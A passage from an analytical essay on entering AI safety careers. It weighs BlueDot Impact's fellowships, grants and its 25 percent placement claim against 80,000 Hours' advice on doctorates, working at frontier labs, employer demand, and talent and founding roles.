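A fellowship would give the engineer a mentor and a better research record, but the deadlines for the next rounds have passed. MATS and LASR closed applications for their winter rounds in September. Anthropic accepts applications continuously, but its deadline for the January cohort was 18 October. If the engineer got into MATS next summer, the $15,000 stipend would cover their usual spending of about $12,000 over the 12 weeks, but they would still have to leave their job or negotiate a long absence.

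They might request a six-month Career Transition Grant of $24,000 for living costs and $3,000 for computing. They could have an answer before Christmas, but they would have to resign to take the money. They would also be asking BlueDot to fund them on the evidence of one short project and a career in another field.

The engineer should probably apply for jobs and Anthropic's next cohort now, without resigning. They could also ask for a $1,000 Rapid Grant to run a larger experiment at weekends. If, by March, several employers had given them work tests and then turned them down for lack of research experience, they would have a specific gap to describe in a transition grant application and a second project to mention when they reapply. If no employer had replied, they would have less reason to think that six months of full-time work would be enough.

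If they had already lost their job, they should apply for the grant straight away, since they would have no job to give up to meet the full-time condition. If they lived in Bangalore, BlueDot couldn't send them a grant. A fellowship might then be their best source of paid time, since MATS sponsors American visas where needed and LASR helps with British ones.

### The 25 percent placement figure

BlueDot's most prominent evidence that its help works is its claim that 25 percent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. BlueDot doesn't define the phrase, so readers can't tell whether it includes fellowships, grant-funded work or jobs outside AI. The claim also refers only to "a course", which could mean its governance or biosecurity courses as well as the technical one, and it isn't clear whether BlueDot counted every graduate or only those it could reach.

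The figure is also hard to reconcile with the "100s" of alumni whom BlueDot Impact counts as now working on making AI go well. A quarter of the 10,000 people trained would be 2,500, while "100s" normally means fewer than 1,000. If all the impactful roles were in AI and people stayed in them, the 25 percent could apply to a group of fewer than 4,000 graduates. The difference could arise because some people never finish a course, others finished less than six months ago, and some graduates work in biosecurity, but no one can check this unless BlueDot publishes the underlying counts.

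A job placement rate can change a great deal depending on whether it includes graduates who don't reply. *Why Our Job Placement Numbers Just Went Down a Bit*, by the training charity Generation, describes how the charity used to leave out graduates it had lost touch with. If 400 of a course's 1,000 graduates reply and 100 of them have suitable jobs, the placement rate is 25 percent among those who replied, but could be as low as 10 percent among all graduates.

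Even a complete count wouldn't show how many people found roles because of the course. BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applicants to its AGI Strategy course and looks for people who are already applying for jobs, building things and talking to people in the field. Many of the people it admits might have found a role anyway. Without a comparison group, the 25 percent can at most show that such moves are fairly common among graduates.

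BlueDot could learn more by choosing at random among suitable applicants whenever it had too few places, then following those admitted and those turned away for six months. If 25 percent of those admitted found roles and 20 percent of those turned away did, the course would have raised the share finding roles by about five percentage points. Each group would need roughly 560 people for a difference of that size to reach the 95 percent margin of error. BlueDot has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so it could probably run such a trial if enough suitable people applied.

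## How the advice compares with 80,000 Hours and other guides

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do a lot of good. Its page *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, last updated in September 2026, gathers its material on AI careers. The closest equivalent to BlueDot's advice is *AI safety technical research*, a long career review that covers topics from learning Python to choosing a doctoral supervisor. Parts of the review are old, including a salary figure from 2020 and a 2022 estimate that about 300 people worked on technical approaches to the most serious AI risks.

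80,000 Hours recommends BlueDot's alignment course under its former name, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and BlueDot lists the 80,000 Hours career review as optional reading. Rogers-Smith, whose careers guide BlueDot republished, helped with that review, and the guide and the review use the same hiring benchmarks from DeepMind and Anthropic. Where the two agree, they are therefore not independent opinions.

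| Question | BlueDot | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work suit you? | Try a small project if you can code | Try programming, maths and deep learning, then perhaps an ordinary machine learning job |
| What should you do first? | Take a course and do a project, or apply now if your portfolio is strong | Apply now if you are a strong engineer; otherwise build skills |
| Should you take a doctorate? | Rarely funds one | Close to the default for future research leads; most jobs don't need one |
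| How long will the move take? | No general estimate | Under a year for some exceptional people, possibly several years for others |
| Which roles should you consider? | Start from a problem; consider founding, talent and operations roles | Nine AI career paths; within technical research, lead roles probably have the most impact |
| Should you work at a frontier AI company? | Lists Anthropic's fellowship; assigns no reading on the choice | A good place to learn, with some risk of doing harm |
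| What personal help is there? | Group calls, some introductions, advice for grant recipients | Free one-to-one advice and introductions |

### Fit, first steps and time

BlueDot's test of fit takes a few weeks at most. 80,000 Hours thinks the best trial for many people is a slower one, working as a machine learning engineer outside safety. It thinks people generally need a quantitative background, though not necessarily in computer science. It also points out that people may come to enjoy work as they gain expertise. Someone who hates a 25-hour project may only have hated being a beginner, so the project is weak evidence that the work doesn't suit them.

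People drawn to theory will get more from 80,000 Hours, because BlueDot's suggested projects are mostly experiments and software. The 80,000 Hours review suggests asking whether you could have got into a top-ten doctoral programme in maths or theoretical computer science if you had spent your undergraduate years trying. It also says that in 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical work, was open to people with no research background. The centre looked for creativity, experience with algorithms or proofs, broad mathematical knowledge, and evidence that the applicant had thought a lot about alignment.

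The two organisations differ most over what people should do when nobody will hire them yet. BlueDot suggests doing a project, and offers grants to people who need time to do more. 80,000 Hours puts more weight on ordinary employment, and thinks the best way to become a good machine learning engineer is to get a job as one. One of its advisers, who has spoken to hundreds of people about AI careers, tells those without relevant experience that they may need to spend a year in a job outside the field. The adviser also suggests sending about a quarter of applications to dream jobs, half to the main target, and some of the rest to jobs that build skills.

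For a junior programmer, the ordinary job is probably the better choice. It pays, lasts longer than a project, and gives them experience working on other people's code. An engineer who already has that experience would gain less from another year of it.

The same adviser thinks efficient, driven people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months. A research engineer in Christchurch, New Zealand, tells newcomers to expect about a year of learning and job hunting, and to make sure they can afford it. The adviser includes policy and operations roles, while the engineer is writing for people who want to do research engineering and may still have to learn PyTorch, the standard library for building neural networks. Neither estimate is based on data about how long people took.

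Budgeting for the year is safer. For the Toronto engineer who spends $4,000 a month, that means $48,000 instead of $12,000, which is a good reason to keep a salary for as long as possible. The engineer in Christchurch isn't wholly independent of BlueDot, either. BlueDot rejected them from a course, then hired them after they had taught its material at their university.

*Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects advice mainly from one-to-one conversations at EAGxOxford, an effective altruism conference. Madeleine L thinks most of it comes down to one attendee's suggestion: "Do things. Ideally with other people." Other people help because newcomers need to revise their views quickly, which requires having some views to begin with. The adviser at 80,000 Hours similarly wants applicants to have opinions, even tentative ones, on how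 fast AI will progress and which problems matter most.

Talking to people in person adds to BlueDot's advice to publish a project, because they will usually respond, whereas a write-up may attract no comments. But Madeleine L presents the advice from one effective altruism conference as possibilities to test, and the people there may have learned much of it from the same guides.

People who haven't chosen a direction can also get individual advice more easily from 80,000 Hours. BlueDot's regular calls are for groups, and its one-to-one support is mostly for people it has already selected or funded. Someone deciding between research and policy could talk to 80,000 Hours first and then test their choice with a BlueDot project.

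### Whether to take a doctorate

80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit of a PhD is practice at setting and carrying out a research agenda. Research leads have to decide which experiments are worth running, and PhD students spend years making such decisions and finding out which were wrong. The vast majority of research leads have a PhD, although some might have become leads without one.

A PhD takes four to six years. Getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably requires a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference, and some people spend a year or two as a research assistant to get them. Someone who started the PhD in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033, while someone who began one or two years of preparation then would finish between 2032 and 2035. Many students also find the work isolating, and how much they learn depends heavily on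 their supervisor, who is hard to judge in advance.

80,000 Hours thinks transformative AI could plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s, but argues that the decision to do a PhD shouldn't depend much on the timing. It reasons that people's fit for particular roles varies so much that choosing the right path matters more than losing a few years. Students can also do useful safety research during a PhD, and can drop out if AI moves faster than expected. The early years of any career involve a lot of learning anyway.

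Whether this argument works depends on *T*, the number of years in which research can still affect how AI turns out. To use invented numbers, suppose a doctoral student does half as much good per year as a contributor, and a research lead does twice as much. Someone who takes a five-year doctorate and then leads research produces 2.5 + 2(*T* − 5) contributor-years of work, while someone who stays a contributor produces *T*. The doctorate is better only if *T* is more than 7.5 years, so for a student starting in autumn 2027, research would have to remain useful beyond spring 2035.

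The comparison changes again if a contributor can become a lead without a doctorate. 80,000 Hours says this is possible, and it should be easier at some large labs, where the two roles are blurring. A contributor promoted after three years produces 3 + 2(*T* − 3) contributor-years, which is 4.5 more than the doctoral student for any *T* above five. Promotion isn't certain, but if *T* is 12, the job has the higher expected output when the chance of promotion is above one half, even assuming that everyone with a doctorate becomes a lead. The choice therefore depends on whether a particular employer would let a particular person become a lead this way. An applicant can ask how many of the employer's current leads did so.

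*On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (Isola, 2026) defends the doctorate against the worry that AI is moving too fast. Isola, who supervises doctoral students at MIT, thinks people will still need about as many hours as before to understand a subject deeply, because the limit is the human brain, and that human experts will matter for a long time even if machines become smarter than they are. Isola tells students who fear their topic will be obsolete in five years that a PhD student's job is to look for the frontier of knowledge, and that they can follow the frontier when it moves.

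That is a good answer for a student who worries about choosing the wrong topic, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between a doctorate and a safety job, since people in jobs also gain expertise and change topics. Isola is writing for students who have already started a PhD in AI, and so has less reason to discuss the alternatives.

BlueDot Impact considers a degree an indirect route for most people and has a rule against funding one, though it allows exceptions. The rule fits a grant that pays for a defined period of full-time work under a plan that may change. A student whose university already pays a stipend may also struggle to explain what the grant would add.

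The entry requirements for fellowships partly support BlueDot's advice. Most of the programmes on Larkin's map require neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning publications. But Larkin chose programmes open to people outside the usual academic routes, so the map can't show how often employers want a PhD for senior posts. BlueDot's rule makes sense for someone who wants to be an engineer or a research contributor. An aspiring research lead with a good supervisor and a safety-relevant topic has a much stronger case for a PhD, and should look for funding elsewhere.

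### Working at a frontier AI company

80,000 Hours says Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the top three companies for learning empirical research, because they combine good engineering with cutting-edge research. It also warns that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of harm, because an engineer may end up making models more capable, perhaps while building the skills for a safety role. People in the field disagree about how bad that is, and 80,000 Hours refers readers to a separate article on the question and to its advisers.

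The disagreement is partly about how much one employee matters. If the company could easily hire someone equally good, the engineer adds little to its progress but still learns from the job. An unusually able engineer adds more, so has more reason to ask exactly what the job involves, including whether it is on a safety team or a team that trains the company's next model.

BlueDot gives the choice less attention in its career unit, where none of the assigned readings is about it. Elsewhere, it has published at least one dissenting example, a profile of Ashyana-Jasmine Kachra titled "Quitting OpenAI When Everyone Else Wanted In" (BlueDot Impact, 2026). Since the unit points participants to Anthropic's fellowship, they would benefit from reading the profile before they apply.

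### What employers ask for

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* covers what 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations said about whom they expected to hire, how people could gain the necessary skills, and which qualities were hardest to find. BlueDot's courses came first among the programmes that several respondents recommended, followed by the Talos Fellowship in European AI policy, MATS, the Centre for the Governance of AI's fellowships, the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, and Pivotal.

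This is the best outside evidence in BlueDot's favour, because the respondents hire people and 80,000 Hours doesn't run the courses. Its strength is hard to judge without the number of mentions. BlueDot also trains thousands of people a year, far more than a selective fellowship can take, so leaders are more likely to have heard of it or met its alumni. They may have named it as the obvious place to start without thinking that it prepares people best.

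Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, enough background in AI safety to be hired. They made an exception for technical AI research, so their view doesn't apply to graduates of the Technical AI Safety course who want research jobs.

BlueDot Impact heard similar views when it spoke to more than ten organisations. Hiring managers wanted people who could "hit the ground running", which BlueDot illustrated with composite profiles. One is an engineer who has shipped good code somewhere demanding, such as a large technology company or a fast-growing start-up, and can turn vague requirements into a working system. Another is a research lead who is a recognised expert and has taken projects from the first question to publication. They don't need years of experience in AI safety, but they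 do need to care about the risks and be able to explain why.

Caring about AI safety matters partly because the organisations, which have fewer than 50 staff, can't match the salaries at big technology companies. They therefore look for people with other reasons to join. BlueDot says they treat its AGI Strategy course as a strong signal of motivation. This is plausible because the course takes 30 hours, but BlueDot makes the claim in a post that ends by inviting readers to apply for the course.

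A short course and a small project can meet this demand for someone who already has most of what employers want. An engineer with six years' experience has shipped code and worked with vague requirements. The course gives them the background they lack, and the project gives an employer something relevant to read. A recent graduate who has done the same course and project still hasn't shown that they can take responsibility for a large piece of work, and another 25-hour project won't show it. They probably need a fellowship, a demanding job or a much longer project.

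MATS Research reached a related conclusion from its late-2025 interviews. Its six recommendations for training programmes include access to production codebases (the large bodies of code that organisations run) and standardised evaluations by mentors. A solo replication offers neither, because its author rarely has to work within a system that other people depend on and has no mentor who has watched them for three months and can compare them with other fellows.

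Small projects are better at showing another quality employers look for, the willingness to get things done. Kasewa, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists this willingness, as opposed to staying in "learning mode", among the most sought-after qualities. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey also strongly recommended working in public, because employers need to see that an applicant is capable, energetic and reasonable. A finished project is good evidence of energy. Someone who has taken four courses and published nothing should probably do a small project before taking another course.

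### The case for talent, operations and founding roles

In 2026 BlueDot increasingly encouraged technical people to consider work other than research. In October it published Chris Strahle's "If you are awesome at technical work, do talent", with a subtitle about how Strahle's identity "got in the way of impact". Talent work means finding, teaching and supporting the people who will do the research or policy work. Two weeks later it published Li-Lian Ang's "Don't just get a job, solve the problem", about starting from a problem. Other posts and events that year argued that AI safety needs founders, start-ups and generalists.

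Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's chief executive, estimates that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well, and considers talent the bottleneck. In a field that small, someone who brings in several good researchers could achieve more than they would by only doing research. Ryan Kidd, the guest on BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*, left quantum physics and now helps run MATS, which has trained many more researchers than Kidd could have matched by working alone.

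Employers' answers partly support this. The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed struggled to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and Europeans who know about AI. Kasewa lists founders, grantmakers, programme leads, and operations staff as in short supply. Like BlueDot, 80,000 Hours recommends field-building and grantmaking, which it includes among its nine AI career paths.

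Chiefs of staff are in short supply, but technical people won't necessarily be good at the job. According to *Scaling organisations making AI go well career review*, a chief of staff helps a leader do more and better work, with duties that depend on what the leader needs. 80,000 Hours thinks the job mostly takes organisation-building skills. A gifted programmer who dislikes meetings may be bad at it, and an experienced manager from another field may learn enough about AI safety in a few months to do it well.

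Research leads are scarce too. Kasewa's list includes them, and 80,000 Hours says technical jobs are hard to get because there is a shortage of managers. Every potential research lead who moves into recruitment leaves one fewer person to supervise the recruits. Strahle's title addresses people who are "awesome" at technical work, whose departure would hurt research teams most.

The value of talent work also depends on how many people would have entered the field anyway. Suppose four staff run a programme that helps 20 people a year into research jobs, and 16 of the 20 would have found similar jobs without it. The programme has then added four researchers, or one per staff member. A staff member who could have done equally good research has given up a year of it to add one researcher, who makes up the loss in their first year and adds a gain every further year they stay. If all 20 would have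 found similar jobs anyway, the programme has not added any researchers.

The case for founding is stronger than the case for recruitment if the main shortage is of places. Some fellowships already turn away about 97 percent of applicants, so recruiting more would mostly add to the rejections. A founder who starts a good research organisation creates jobs for people who are already applying. But founders need money, staff and a problem they understand, and a recent course graduate may have none of these. BlueDot also has an interest in the argument, since it is expanding and needs people for the kind of work it recommends.

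Starting from a problem is easier to defend as advice on how to spend one's evenings. A commenter on *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, a forum post with a similar message, notes that employers are pessimistic about applicants and struggle to tell who is excellent. Public work makes that easier, which helps both sides. 80,000 Hours recently hired someone it had noticed because he built a matching platform to fill a gap in how AI safety organisations find staff. He still went through a multi-stage assessment before getting the offer, and most people who build something useful won't be noticed so quickly. A newcomer with rent to pay can apply for open jobs while working on a problem they care about.
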